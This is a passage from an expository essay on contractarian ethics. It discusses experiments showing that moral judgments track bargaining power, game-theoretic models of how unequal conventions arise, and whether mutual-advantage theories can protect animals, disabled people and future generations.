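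Binmore is unimpressed by the signals because, he says, any newspaper is full of stories about people who deceived others successfully. He makes the same complaint about Gauthier. His answer to the dilemma is that fairness evolved when our ancestors could see who was cheating but did not yet have enough language to negotiate. Today, he says, we use fairness mainly where negotiating is impossible or would take more time than it is worth.

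His account of the weights gives him a partial answer to the worry that fair-minded people would lose out. Once the weights have adjusted, a strong person who asks what is fair gets as much as one who bargains hard, and avoids the argument. But this doesn't explain why our ancestors would have started using anything like the original position when they could have let the strongest choose first. Chimpanzees and gorillas live in hierarchies without having language.

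## Whether moral judgments and norms follow bargaining power

Binmore expects people's ideas of fairness to drift towards the terms they could have got by bargaining, and Harman attributed our weak duty to help others to the strong bargaining position of the rich. If they are right, ordinary moral judgments should favour whoever would lose less without an agreement and hold the weaker party to stricter standards. Psychologists have recently begun to test this prediction, and other researchers have used computer models and laboratory bargaining to study how unequal norms arise.

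### A ring and a watch at the bottom of a well

Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024), in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, asked people to judge short stories. In one, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has less bargaining power because he loses more if they give up and go home.

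To see what they would agree to, suppose the ring is worth 100 to Frank, the watch is worth 10 to Sam, and getting muddy is worth −6 to either of them. Both get 0 if they leave everything in the well.

| Who climbs down | Frank's gain | Sam's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 94 | 10 | 104 | 940 |
| Sam | 100 | 4 | 104 | 400 |

Under the Nash bargaining solution, Frank goes down. Tossing a coin would give them 97 and 7 on average, a product of only 679. A utilitarian who adds up the gains has no reason to prefer either man.

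Gauthier's rule also sends Frank, since if he climbs he loses 6 per cent of what he could have had, whereas Sam would lose 60 per cent. Binmore's formula with equal weights does too, because it favours the option that brings their gains closer together. Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that their results are hard to explain on Binmore's and Gauthier's theories, because both limit the use of bargaining power. This seems premature, since neither theory removes the advantage Sam gets from caring less about his watch, and Binmore thinks fairness comes to match power in the long run. Researchers can use the stories to test whether people's judgments resemble the results of a bargain, but not to determine which bargaining theory is right.

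### Stricter standards for the weaker party

Le Pargneux and Cushman ran five preregistered experiments with 3,025 participants in the United States. Participants rated how morally appropriate an action was from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate), with 50 meaning neither. In the first experiment, some participants judged Sam for asking Frank to climb down, and others judged Frank for asking Sam in an otherwise identical story. Sam's request averaged 62 and Frank's averaged 39. In the second experiment, one man refuses to go, so the other does. Sam's refusal averaged 59 and Frank's averaged 32.

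The table shows the averages across all the stories. Cohen's d is the gap between the two ratings measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Action | Main source of power | Stronger party | Weaker party | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the other to do it | Less at stake | 60.2 | 42.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Refuses to do it | Less at stake | 53.3 | 32.1 | 0.81 |
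| 4 | Refuses, with five kinds of rating | Less at stake | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| 5a | Asks the other to do it | Better alternatives | 54.3 | 52.0 | 0.13 |
| 5b | Refuses to do it | Better alternatives | 39.9 | 32.9 | 0.44 |

In the second experiment, participants were roughly neutral about the stronger party refusing but thought it somewhat inappropriate for the weaker party to refuse. The fourth experiment added ratings of blame and character, and participants also thought less of the weaker man as a person when he refused.

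In earlier economic experiments, players with more power often kept more money and considered this fair, but they were judging their own case. Le Pargneux and Cushman's participants had no personal stake in what they judged, though people may judge differently when real money or a real friendship is involved.

The effect was much weaker when power came from having alternatives. In one of these stories, Brian and George each want the other to make a day-long trip to close a deal. Brian could make a similar deal with someone else, but George's company is at risk without this deal. Participants thought George's request only slightly less appropriate than Brian's.

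In another story, the heating fails in a building just before a snowstorm, and only one of two neighbours has somewhere else to stay. Participants were, if anything, kinder to the man with nowhere to go when he asked his neighbour to deal with the repair company, but the difference was not statistically significant. Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that participants assumed something was stopping him from doing it himself. Participants may also have felt that his need gave him a claim to help that he could not have got by bargaining.

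### Does it matter how much weaker someone is?

The third experiment varied how much the weaker man had at stake when he refused. In one story, Frank lost a bracelet, a gold chain or his wedding ring. In another, a man stood to earn a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000 from a deal. Le Pargneux and Cushman predicted that refusing would look worse as the stakes rose. Participants' judgments did depend on which man was weaker, but they barely changed with how much weaker he was, with an average rating of 32.5 at the lowest stakes and 31.0 at the highest.

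This damages the bargaining accounts less than it seems to, because the terms can only become so unequal when one person has to do the whole job. If Frank's ring were worth 10, the same as Sam's watch, Nash bargainers would toss a fair coin. If the ring were worth more, they would load the coin against Frank. He would go down three times in four if it were worth 13 and every time if it were worth 16, so raising its value from 16 to 100 would make no difference.

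The ratings would therefore stay flat if even the lowest stakes were past that point. This is plausible for a $1,000 bonus, but less so for a story about two friends buying $100 football tickets, in which one has a coupon and somebody has to queue for an hour. Participants were no more tolerant of his refusal when the coupon was worth $20 than when it was worth $90. They may just have used a simple rule, such as "whoever has more at stake should do it".

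### Other explanations of the same judgments

People could hold that rule without thinking about bargaining. Perhaps they believe effort should be in proportion to benefit, so Frank should do more because he gets more out of it. The story with the largest effect fits this well. Two colleagues need a client's signature before his flight leaves, and only one of them will get a $100,000 bonus. Participants gave a rating of 73 to the colleague who wouldn't get the bonus for asking the other to rush to the airport, and 30 to the one who would get it for asking the same. Many people would say the one who gets the bonus should make the trip, without needing to consider what happens if the two fail to agree.

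Le Pargneux and Cushman reply that the rule may be a shortcut we acquired through evolution or experience, because it usually gives the same answer as a negotiation. That may be true, but it makes the bargaining account harder to test, since any rule that usually agrees with a bargain would then count in its favour. They also acknowledge that the rule might be one that nobody could reasonably reject. If so, the results fit Scanlon's contractualism as well as they fit contractarianism.

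A utilitarian could explain the results by assuming that mud bothers a man less when he has just recovered his wedding ring. Le Pargneux and Cushman doubt that people make such fine assumptions about one another's feelings, and they think that if this explanation were right, the results' match with bargaining theory would be a suspicious coincidence. Lloyd argues more generally, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, that Levine and colleagues overstate how many moral judgments rival theories have trouble explaining. The rival theories seem to do reasonably well with these stories.

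### Negotiations and donations

An experiment can separate these explanations better if it keeps the inequality but removes the negotiation. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked people for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two parties, one of whom was better off. In one study, the two were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another they could trade with a third party instead. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party in both, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money came from a donation, participants favoured the disadvantaged party.

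Ann and Ben's ten units from the first section illustrate the reversal. Ann's fallback of 4 got her 7 units in the negotiation and left Ben with 3. Now suppose Ann already has 4 units, Ben has none, and a donor has ten to give away. To leave them with equal totals, the donor should give 3 to Ann and 7 to Ben.

The preprint *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions* had 887 participants. *Hard bargains and even splits* found the same pattern among 6,304 people in nine countries, so the pattern is not unique to Americans.

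Roberts-Gaal and colleagues conclude that an existing inequality shifts judgments in the stronger party's favour only when it gives that party bargaining power. Ann can refuse a deal, but she can't stop a donor from giving money to Ben. This explains why her advantage stops helping her, but not why people then favour Ben rather than splitting the gift equally. A contractarian might say that people who don't know who will be poor would agree to insure one another, as Binmore's foragers did. But they would also have reason to insure against being the weaker party in a negotiation, and participants did not favour the weaker party in negotiations. It seems simpler to say that people have more than one standard of fairness and that the situation affects which one they use.

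People also reject some outcomes that bargaining theory selects. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe (2026) asked participants about two outcomes that were supposed to be rational. More than 80 per cent called one of them immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer about the other. Malter and Metcalfe conclude that such agreements may be immoral or have nothing to do with morality.

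That is good evidence against the claim that people approve of whatever rational bargainers would agree to. It is weaker evidence against the claim that bargaining power has *some* influence on moral judgment, because one or two unpopular outcomes can't refute that claim. Contractarians also disagree about which bargains should count. Gauthier would expect people to condemn terms that someone got by seizing another's goods, and Le Pargneux and Cushman suppose that people would also condemn a mafia boss who used his power for extortion. None of their stories tests these predictions, because the weaker party always gains, even if he does the unpleasant job.

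### What people are used to

Binmore and colleagues found in 1993 that people's views of fairness can depend on their recent experience of bargaining. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, they had participants practise against computer opponents that steered different groups towards different divisions. The participants then bargained with one another. The groups settled on different divisions, and when asked what was fair, participants tended to name a division close to their own group's.

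This supports Binmore's view that people come to think of an established arrangement as fair. It doesn't show that the arrangement has to reflect power, because the groups' different starting points led them to different conclusions even though they were playing the same game.

A norm can survive even when it seems to go against the balance of power. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, explains one of Binmore's results with a game in which a proposer divides four euros. The proposer can offer two euros, which the responder automatically accepts, or offer one and keep three. If the responder rejects the offer of one euro, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept it, so the proposer appears to be in control.

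Suppose, however, that 90 per cent of proposers make the equal offer and 90 per cent of responders reject the low one. A proposer who makes a low offer gets three euros one time in ten, or 0.30 on average, compared with 2 for an equal offer. A responder who switches to accepting every offer gains one euro one time in ten, or 0.10 on average. Proposers therefore have a strong reason to keep to the norm, while responders have only a weak reason to abandon it. Low offers may disappear before many responders learn to accept them. After that, responders lose nothing by being willing to reject low offers, and the norm can last as long as at least a third of them remain willing.

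### How unequal conventions arise

Conventions can also develop in favour of one group. Economists and philosophers model this with a demand game like Skyrms's division of a cake, except that if the players' demands add up to more than the cake, each player gets a fallback, which need not be zero. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) points out that people face such problems whenever they divide food, tools or the work of a shared job.

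Suppose Ann and Ben belong to different groups, and each can demand either 4 or 6 units out of ten. If both demand 6, they get only their fallbacks. A demand for 4 always succeeds. If Ann's fallback is 0, she does better on average by demanding 6 only when more than two thirds of the people she meets demand 4. If her fallback is 3, the threshold falls to one third, because she loses less when the other person also demands 6. People with good fallbacks therefore risk less by demanding more, and the people they deal with learn to ask for less, even if nobody makes a threat.

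Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, apply models of this kind to academics who share the work and rewards of joint projects. The less powerful partner can end up disadvantaged if the other has a more secure career or less to lose when the collaboration fails. A junior researcher who needs the publication may do more of the work, and over time everyone may come to expect this of junior researchers.

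The economist H. Peyton Young had already proved a more general result in 1993. People in his model belong to two populations, remember some of the demands they have encountered, and usually make the demand that would have done best against those. In the long run, the most stable convention between the populations is the Nash bargaining solution. People can therefore arrive at it by trial and error, without being as rational as Nash's bargainers.

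These models treat everyone in a group as equally powerful. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, allow members of the same group to have different fallbacks, and find that even one powerful member makes it more likely that a convention will favour the whole group. Someone from the other group can then have a good fallback and still get less. Economists have argued that women do more housework because they would usually be worse off after a divorce, but women who earn as much as their husbands, or more, still tend to do more of it. LaCroix and O'Connor suggest that their result may help explain this. If they are right, what people expect of a particular woman depends partly on the bargaining position that women in general have had.

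### Being in a small group

The philosopher Justin Bruner found that a group can end up with less just because it is small. Members of a minority meet members of the majority more often than majority members meet them, so the minority learns faster how to deal with the majority. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner calls the resulting disadvantage the cultural Red King effect, after a similar effect in biology in which the species that evolves more slowly gets the better deal.

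Learning fast can be a disadvantage. Suppose everyone's fallback is 0, and at first people are equally likely to demand 4 or 6. Demanding 4 gets you 4, while demanding 6 gets you 3 on average, so both groups start learning to demand 4, but the minority learns faster. Once more than two thirds of the minority demand 4, members of the majority do better by demanding 6, and the minority then has no reason to change.

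O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, finds that risk aversion strengthens the Red King effect. But the effect does not occur in every game, and in some games fast learners do better because they learn sooner to make high demands. Amadae and Watts (2023), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, find that in coercive bargaining, majorities gain the advantage when conflict is high and minorities gain it when conflict is low.

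Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people. In each of 14 sessions, a computer program sorted eight people into a group of six and a group of two. They played 100 rounds of the game with demands of 4 and 6, always against someone from the other group, and could earn real money. The two minority members played in every round, and the others in about a third of them. None of the participants knew there were groups, so prejudice could not affect the result.

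In the first twenty rounds, both groups demanded 4 about equally often. In the last twenty, minority members demanded 4 69 per cent of the time and majority members 50 per cent. Someone who gets 6 when the other person demands 4 ends up 2 units ahead, so this gap was worth about 0.4 units per encounter to the majority.

The evidence is only suggestive. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Mohseni and colleagues say the experiment had too few sessions to detect an effect of this size reliably. The minority demanded 4 more often than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions, and in one session the majority demanded it more often by a wide margin. Mohseni and colleagues also removed the option to ask for an equal share, so that people's attachment to fairness wouldn't hide the effect, but in ordinary life people often split things equally when they can.

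If the effect occurs outside the laboratory, it is a problem for the view that norms simply reflect bargaining power, because unequal norms can develop between people with equal bargaining power. Everyone in the experiment had the same fallback, so the Nash solution would have given both groups 5 on average.

### How people judge and how they should judge

If moral judgments partly follow bargaining power, that gives some support to Harman's and Binmore's accounts of where those judgments come from. It doesn't follow that Frank really ought to climb down the well. An error theorist thinks there is no such fact, so she can't count any survey as evidence of one. A contractarian who wants to justify Frank's duty has to show that he and Sam both have reason to accept the rule, and strangers' approval doesn't settle this.

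However, strangers' judgments do affect what people have reason to do. If others blame Frank for refusing but excuse Sam, Frank loses more by refusing, which weakens his bargaining position. Le Pargneux and Cushman worry that such judgments help inequality persist. For example, Brian, who already has more business partners, gets the benefits of his deal with George without making the trip, and people think this is appropriate.

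Mohseni and colleagues raise a similar worry about Robert Nozick's view that any distribution is just if people reached it from a just starting point by just exchanges. In the demand game, both people gain from every successful exchange, and nobody is forced to take part, yet members of one group may regularly get 4 while members of the other get 6. Mohseni and colleagues think Nozick's followers must give up either his theory or the belief that things like race and gender shouldn't determine who gets more.

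Contractarians face a related difficulty. A member of the smaller group does better by accepting 4 than by holding out and getting nothing, so she has a reason to comply each time. She also has a reason to want a convention that gives her 5, but mutual advantage gives the larger group no reason to agree to it, since its members would go from 6 to 5. She might do better to appeal to the standard people apply to donations, because many members of the larger group already accept it.

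## People and animals with little or nothing to bargain with

In the bargaining experiments, a member of the smaller group often got bad terms, but she could refuse them, and the other player then lost something too. Many animals, some severely disabled people and everyone who will be born after we die can't offer us anything or threaten us, so an agreement for mutual advantage gives them no terms.

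### Bad terms and no terms

Levine and colleagues consider a worker who accepts a very low wage and very poor conditions because she has no better option. Suppose she and an employer can produce 100 together, and she gets nothing without the job. If the employer also gets nothing without her, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 50 each. If he could get 80 by hiring someone else, and we treat that as his disagreement point, he gets 90 and she gets 10. If he could get 98 without her, she gets 1.

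On the simplest agreement-based view, nothing is wrong with any of these arrangements, since both people do better than they would otherwise. Levine and colleagues concede that many people find something wrong with the exploited worker's deal. They add that contractarian theories often treat our preference for equal, universal rights as something agreement can't produce. But they think many people also see the appeal of the opposite view, that any arrangement is acceptable if the parties agree to it.

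The worker has some remedies that don't require anyone to stop bargaining. If everyone the employer could hire joined a union, he would get nothing without them, and his advantage would disappear. She could also campaign for a minimum wage. Levine and colleagues suggest that egalitarian rules are easier to explain as the result of a society-wide bargain over standards for many situations, because people are sometimes in the stronger position and sometimes in the weaker, or don't know which they will be in. This explanation works to the extent that people do change places. An employer who expects to remain an employer has less reason to accept an egalitarian rule.

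None of this helps someone who adds nothing to what others can produce without him. Suppose Cal can do work worth at most 5 a day and needs care that costs 20. Ann and Ben would have 15 less if they included him in their agreement, so no division leaves all three better off.

Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, argues that contractarianism doesn't exclude Cal just because he can't understand or sign an agreement. Modern contractarians ask what people *would* agree to, and we can ask that even about someone in a coma. Whether Cal is included depends on whether others have reason to take Cal's interests into account. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer thinks that others have such a reason only if a being has interests, has power, and can adjust its behaviour to what an agreement requires. Eggers replies that power is the most important of these conditions. A being has power, in this sense,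 if it can do things that others want to prevent or secure. The ability to adjust matters because nobody gains by making concessions to a being that will behave the same way regardless.

Some animals pass this test. Eggers points out that horses seem to treat people who feed them well differently from people who don't, which gives their owners a reason to keep treating them well. But being useful is not enough. A farmer has to feed a hen to get eggs, just as he has to oil his tractor to keep it running, but he can take the eggs whether she likes it or not. Whatever he can take by force is part of his disagreement point, so the hen's usefulness strengthens his bargaining position rather than hers.

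### What Hume, Gauthier and Mackie say about the powerless

David Hume imagined the extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), a species of rational creatures living among us but too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. He said this is plainly our situation with regard to animals.

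He added that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and that Europeans had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. So he knew that people can be too quick to decide that others are powerless. He also thought that humanity comes from sympathy, so decent treatment doesn't have to depend on power.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He did not recommend mistreating them, and people who care about them are free to help, but his theory gives people who don't care no moral reason to start.

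Mackie wanted morality to extend to creatures that can never return a favour. He thought that a humane disposition was a vital part of morality, and that people who have one will naturally feel disgust at cruelty and sympathy with suffering wherever they find it. This fits his general view that useful dispositions extend beyond the cases that make them useful. Brandon gives the example of kindness within a family, which is obviously useful to its members. If people extend it to the whole human race, they may set up agencies to relieve hunger and disasters. But Brandon admits that our limited sympathies can just as well lead us to build higher border walls. So the usefulness of kindness among people who depend on one another doesn't determine how far it will spread.

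Levine and colleagues also try to explain why people feel obligations that no bargain would give them. They attribute parents' devotion to natural selection, since infants have as little bargaining power as anyone. They suggest that people treat strangers well by overextending habits that usually benefit them. A shopkeeper, for example, may be as polite to a tourist he will never see again as he is to his regular customers. They also suggest that people may treat the powerless well to impress those who can bargain. Both suggestions are plausible as psychology, but neither gives the shopkeeper a reason to be kind to tourists if he can easily tell them from regulars and no one is watching him.

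### The objections

The political philosopher Brian Barry answered Hume in *Theories of Justice* (1989). Barry said that we normally think justice is especially important when one side is much stronger, but in Hume's account that is exactly when it stops applying. If the colonizers had been as superior as they imagined, then on Hume's account taking everything the Indians had would have been inhumane but not unjust.

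Allen Buchanan objects in *The Morality of Inclusion* (1993) that whether someone can contribute depends partly on what the others have decided to do. A small child can't join in if her family plays bridge, but she can if they play a simpler card game. Someone who can't read may be useful in a farming village but unemployable in a town full of offices. The able may gain a great deal from more demanding cooperation, but the people it shuts out also have an interest in which kind a society chooses. A contractarian cannot count that interest until she has settled who is a party to the contract, and by then the others may already have chosen.

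Sometimes the exclusion is deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carole Pateman and Charles Mills argue that men have had an implicit agreement to dominate women, and that white people have had one, sometimes explicit, to dominate everyone else. A contractarian can reply that excluding women and non-white people is irrational because they have plenty to offer. But it is irrational only if those who exclude them would gain more by cooperating with them than by exploiting them. The strong man in the objection to Harman could get more by plunder than under any agreement, so he has no reason to include his victims, even though they have something to offer. Gauthier's proviso would forbid the plunder, but he addressed it to people who, unlike this man, hope to cooperate.

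Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), accuses the whole social contract tradition of conflating two questions: who makes the principles and whom they are for. Drawing up a contract takes certain abilities, but it doesn't follow that only people with those abilities should benefit from it. Contractualists can adjust their theories to accept this point. Contractarians tie the two questions together on purpose, because in their view each party accepts limits on her conduct only for what she gets in return. As a result, the ability to suffer has no direct bearing on moral standing, which is being owed something for one's own sake. A piglet can suffer but lacks the ability to bargain, which even a company with no feelings has.

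An error theorist need not take Barry's or Nussbaum's convictions as evidence that the powerless really are owed something. But if she is proposing the bargain as a replacement for traditional morality, it matters that many people want a morality that protects those who can't protect themselves.

If she offers the bargain as an explanation of the morality we already have, she faces a different objection. Lloyd argues that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgments their theory cannot easily explain, including judgments about future generations and nonhuman animals. Overextended habits could explain some of these. But if concern for animals were only such a habit, we might expect it to weaken once people noticed that animals will never repay them, whereas most people who love their dogs know this and still love them.

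### Protection through other people's affections

People and animals that can't bargain may still gain moral standing through someone who can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Andrew Cohen in which Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If Jane agrees and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob.

Julia Tanner objects that Rosko's standing depends on what Bob happens to care about. People may agree to protect only certain kinds of animals, and only when this doesn't conflict with their other interests. Strays and most farm animals have no one who cares about them as Bob cares about Rosko. Even Rosko is not very secure, since Bob and Jane can drop the clause protecting him if Bob gets tired of him.

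This reply stays within mutual advantage only if the parties' interests can include concern for others, which Gauthier ruled out. Eggers thinks Hobbes, Gauthier and Stemmer reached such harsh conclusions because they chose a narrow conception of self-interest, which the general idea of a contract doesn't require.

If people's interests include their sympathy for others, an agreement can lead them to act on sympathies too weak to move any of them alone. Suppose that feeding a stray dog costs $5 and is worth $1 to each of ten neighbours. As in Hardin's public-good example, nobody will pay alone, but all ten gain if they agree to feed one dog each. The dogs then get fed because of a bargain they had no part in. But if feeding each dog were worth only 40 cents to each neighbour, the ten meals would be worth $4 to each of them, less than the $5 each would pay, and they would let the dogs starve.

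Gauthier had a good reason for leaving affections out, because people who care about others are easy to exploit. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing ten units, and Ann's small son will suffer if they fail to agree, which she counts as a loss of 4. Ben doesn't care about the boy. The Nash bargaining solution then gives Ann 3 and Ben 7, but she would get 5 if she didn't care either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Dimock worries that this would happen mostly to women, because most cultures train girls to put other people first. Eva Kittay argues that contractarians tend to underestimate the needs of both caregivers and the people they look after. If we ignore Ann's affection, she gets a fair deal, but then nobody is bargaining on her son's behalf.

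### Insurance and trust

Lawrence Becker argues that self-interested people would include almost everyone with a disability in the moral bargain. Many disabled people already contribute, and many others could if someone removed the obstacles. If a ramp costs $20,000 and lets a person do work worth $30,000, there is a gain of $10,000 to share. For people who will never be able to contribute, Becker proposes a social insurance scheme that guarantees a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it. Healthy people have reason to join because they may need that care one day.

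The difficulty is that Cal already needs the care. Suppose that lifelong care costs 100, that 999 healthy people each have a 1 per cent chance of needing it, and that Cal is certain to. Without him, a fair premium is 1. With him, if everyone pays the same, it is about 1.1. Becker's scheme would cost each healthy person very little, so it might be easy to get people to accept it. But they would still do slightly better by leaving Cal out, and if there were many people like him, they would do much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that everyone would have to agree to equal premiums before knowing their own condition, and that it is hard to see how a contractarian could justify this. Couples who want children have a better reason to insure people born with disabilities, since they don't know what their own children will need, but even this reason comes from their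 affection for their children.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis look for something that Cal can contribute. When people trust one another, their agreements work better because they need less enforcement. A disabled person who relies on others for care can decide to put aside her fear of neglect and remain hopeful, which makes her carers more trusting and trustworthy. Silvers and Francis count this as a contribution to the social good.

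They are right that people can contribute more than labour, and the reply stays within mutual advantage when it concerns someone who can decide to trust others. But the trust she creates would have to be worth as much to others as the work and money they put into her care, and they could get trust from people who need less care. A person with a very severe cognitive disability may not be able to decide to trust anyone. The argument might be stronger if it relied on what Ann learns by watching Ben. If he neglects Cal as soon as Cal is of no use to him, she has reason to wonder how he will treat her when she is old. This gives Ben a selfish reason to treat Cal well, at least while Ann is watching.

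### Carruthers on character

Peter Carruthers thinks cruelty to animals is wrong even though animals have no rights. In *Contractualism and Character*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), he imagines an astronaut called Astrid who has left the solar system for good with her grandfather and her cat. The grandfather dies, and Astrid, out of boredom, cuts up his body and feeds it to the cat. He had often said he didn't care what happened to his corpse, and nobody else will ever find out. Carruthers thinks she still does wrong, because of what the act shows about her. Using the body as fishing bait while adrift in the Atlantic would not have shown the same thing.

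Carruthers argues that people drawing up a contract would care about one another's characters because all of them will sometimes need help, and a strict rule can't provide it. If everyone had a duty to replace your lost bus fare, you would receive far more than you needed. He concludes that they would instead agree to develop a general readiness to help when they can do so without a comparable sacrifice. Someone who uses her cat as a dartboard shows an indifference to suffering that is incompatible with this readiness, so on his view she acts wrongly even if, like Astrid, she will never meet another human being.

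Carruthers is a contractualist, but this argument assumes only that people are self-interested and expect to need help, so a contractarian can use it too. It gives grounds to condemn a driver who leaves an injured dog howling at the roadside because she is late for the hairdresser, but not to condemn killing an animal painlessly. Carruthers thinks that when we sympathize with someone who has died, we think of the plans that death cut short, and he doesn't believe that animals have such plans. However, he also says that the pleasure of eating meat is trivial, and that causing suffering for trivial reasons is cruel. Together, these claims seem to count against much farming.

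The protection depends on a psychological link between how people treat animals and how they treat one another. If people could be callous to pigs and reliably kind to their neighbours, as many farmers and butchers seem to be, the contractors would have no reason to object. The protection also depends on custom. Carruthers observes that different cultures honour the dead by burying, burning or even eating them, so cutting up a corpse shows disrespect in some places and not in others. Similarly, if everyone around you keeps hens in tiny cages, others can infer little about your character from your doing the same, even though the hens are no more comfortable.

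Elsewhere in the book, Carruthers gives a separate argument for including all human beings. There is no sharp line between a normal adult and someone with a severe cognitive disability, so a rule that denied rights to people who were not rational enough would be easy to abuse. Anyone might one day lose her rights under it, which gives self-interested people a reason to extend rights to every human being. This argument protects Cal better than either insurance or trust does. It is weakest for people whose condition is unmistakable, such as those who have permanently lost consciousness.

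### Punishing those who neglect the vulnerable

Most of these objections rest on the assumption that only those who contribute to the benefits of cooperation can have a share in them. Peter Vanderschraaf rejects this assumption in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011). He shows that people who gain from cooperating can maintain a practice that also provides for those who can't contribute.

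The harvest example shows how this could work. Each round, Ann and Ben help each other, which leaves each of them 2 better off. Now suppose that each must also spend 1 on caring for Cal, and that anyone who neglects either duty never gets help again. Ann is 1 better off in every round as long as she complies. If she stops helping anyone, she gains 3 in this round, from Ben's help, and nothing afterwards. She therefore complies if

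1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

where δ is again the value now of a point in the next round. This holds when δ is at least 2/3. Without the duty to Cal, the threshold would have been 1/3. So caring for Cal takes more patience, but the arrangement is stable, and all three of them do better than they would if there were no cooperation.

This reply protects Cal without appealing to anyone's affections, and it meets the definition of mutual advantage. But Ann and Ben could also have an arrangement without Cal, which would give them each 2 per round instead of 1. If they are bargaining over which rules to have, both will prefer that arrangement. Once the practice exists, they might also agree to drop it, though this would be hard in a large community where nobody wants to be the first seen neglecting Cal.

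The same kind of punishment can support almost any rule that isn't too burdensome to follow. Ann and Ben could just as easily give up 1 each to polish a statue, or to make Cal's life miserable. Vanderschraaf concludes that the real danger for mutual advantage theories is that they include too much, since the benefits of justice could extend to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. He has shown that a society of self-interested people can look after the vulnerable, but whether it will depends on which of the many stable practices it happens to have.

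### Future people and overlapping generations

We can do a great deal to people who will live in 300 years, but they can't punish us, trust us, charm us or do anything else to us. Barry pointed out that Hume's conditions for justice therefore fail completely between distant generations.

Gauthier answered that generations overlap. Ann deals with people younger than herself, who will deal with people younger still, and this links her indirectly to everyone who will ever live. The young help support the old, and in return the old leave them soil, buildings and institutions in working order. If Ann's generation tried to use up everything, the next one would refuse to cooperate on those terms, partly because it would have to offer acceptable terms to its own successors.

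This gives some protection against damage that appears quickly. If Ann exhausts the soil, her children will notice while she still depends on them. But she could bury waste in containers that will start to leak in 300 years, when she and everyone she bargained with will be dead.

Some of the loss might still pass back to Ann through the chain of generations. Suppose that whenever a generation loses something, the one before it loses 30 per cent as much, because its children can do less for it in old age. If one generation loses 100, its parents lose 30, its grandparents 9 and its great-grandparents 2.7. The generation two further back loses about 0.24. If burying the waste safely meant a loss of 1 for Ann's generation, they would not do it. The percentage is invented, but any figure well below 100 leads to a similar result within a few generations.

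The young are also in a weak bargaining position, because the old decide what to leave them before they can object. By the time Ann's children can negotiate with her, their disagreement point includes whatever soil she has left them.

### Adding a second principle

Hume's solution was to add humanity to justice. T. M. Scanlon likewise says that his contractualism covers only part of morality and there are other reasons not to torture animals. Such a principle could protect everyone the bargain leaves out, but it does not come from mutual advantage. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that even explaining how people actually judge unequal interactions requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

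Philosophers disagree about where the second principle should come from. In *Morality Across Time*, Ball defends a contractualist account on which future people can be wronged because they belong to the same moral relationship as we do. Levine and colleagues suggest that part of our sense of obligation may come from imagining an agreement behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. A veil could protect Cal if the parties don't know whether they are disabled, but it doesn't automatically protect animals. In *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers describes Rawls's parties as rational agents. They know this about themselves, so if animals are not rational agents, none of the parties has to worry about turning out to be a hen. We could thicken the veil so that any of them might be a hen, but only because we had already decided that hens matter.

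An error theorist can't claim to have discovered that hens matter, but she can say that she and many other people care about them and want everyone to follow a rule against cruelty. This basis is no worse than the bargain's, which also starts from what people want. But it gives hens only as much protection as people's concern for them will support. If a ban on small cages would raise the price of eggs by a third, people who care about hens can bargain over how to share the extra cost. They can't use the bargain to work out how much space the hens should have, because a hen has nothing to offer that would determine her share.

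## Whether a bargain can have moral authority

An error theorist can't claim that we owe hens larger cages or that Ann owes Ben the help she promised him. But she can point out that Ann and Ben both do better where people keep promises. How well this replaces the claims she gave up depends on what she wants the bargain to do.

### Three claims about the bargain

Someone who says that morality is a bargain could be making any of these claims:

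- People have the moral rules they have because those rules resemble the results of bargaining.
- Each person has reason to follow the rules, because she does better under them than without them.
- The rules bind everyone, including people who would do better by ignoring them.

A bargain can explain why a rule exists without giving everyone a reason to follow it. If white people agreed among themselves to dominate everyone else, as Mills argues, their agreement explains many rules but gives its victims no reason to obey them. A rule can also benefit everyone without coming from a bargain, as when an engineer designs a town's traffic system on her own.

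An error theorist can accept the bargain as a causal explanation of morality. She can also accept that people have reason to comply with its rules, as long as she keeps the prudential "ought". But she has to reject the claim that the rules bind people whatever their interests, because she thinks nothing has that authority. Mackie took roughly the same position.

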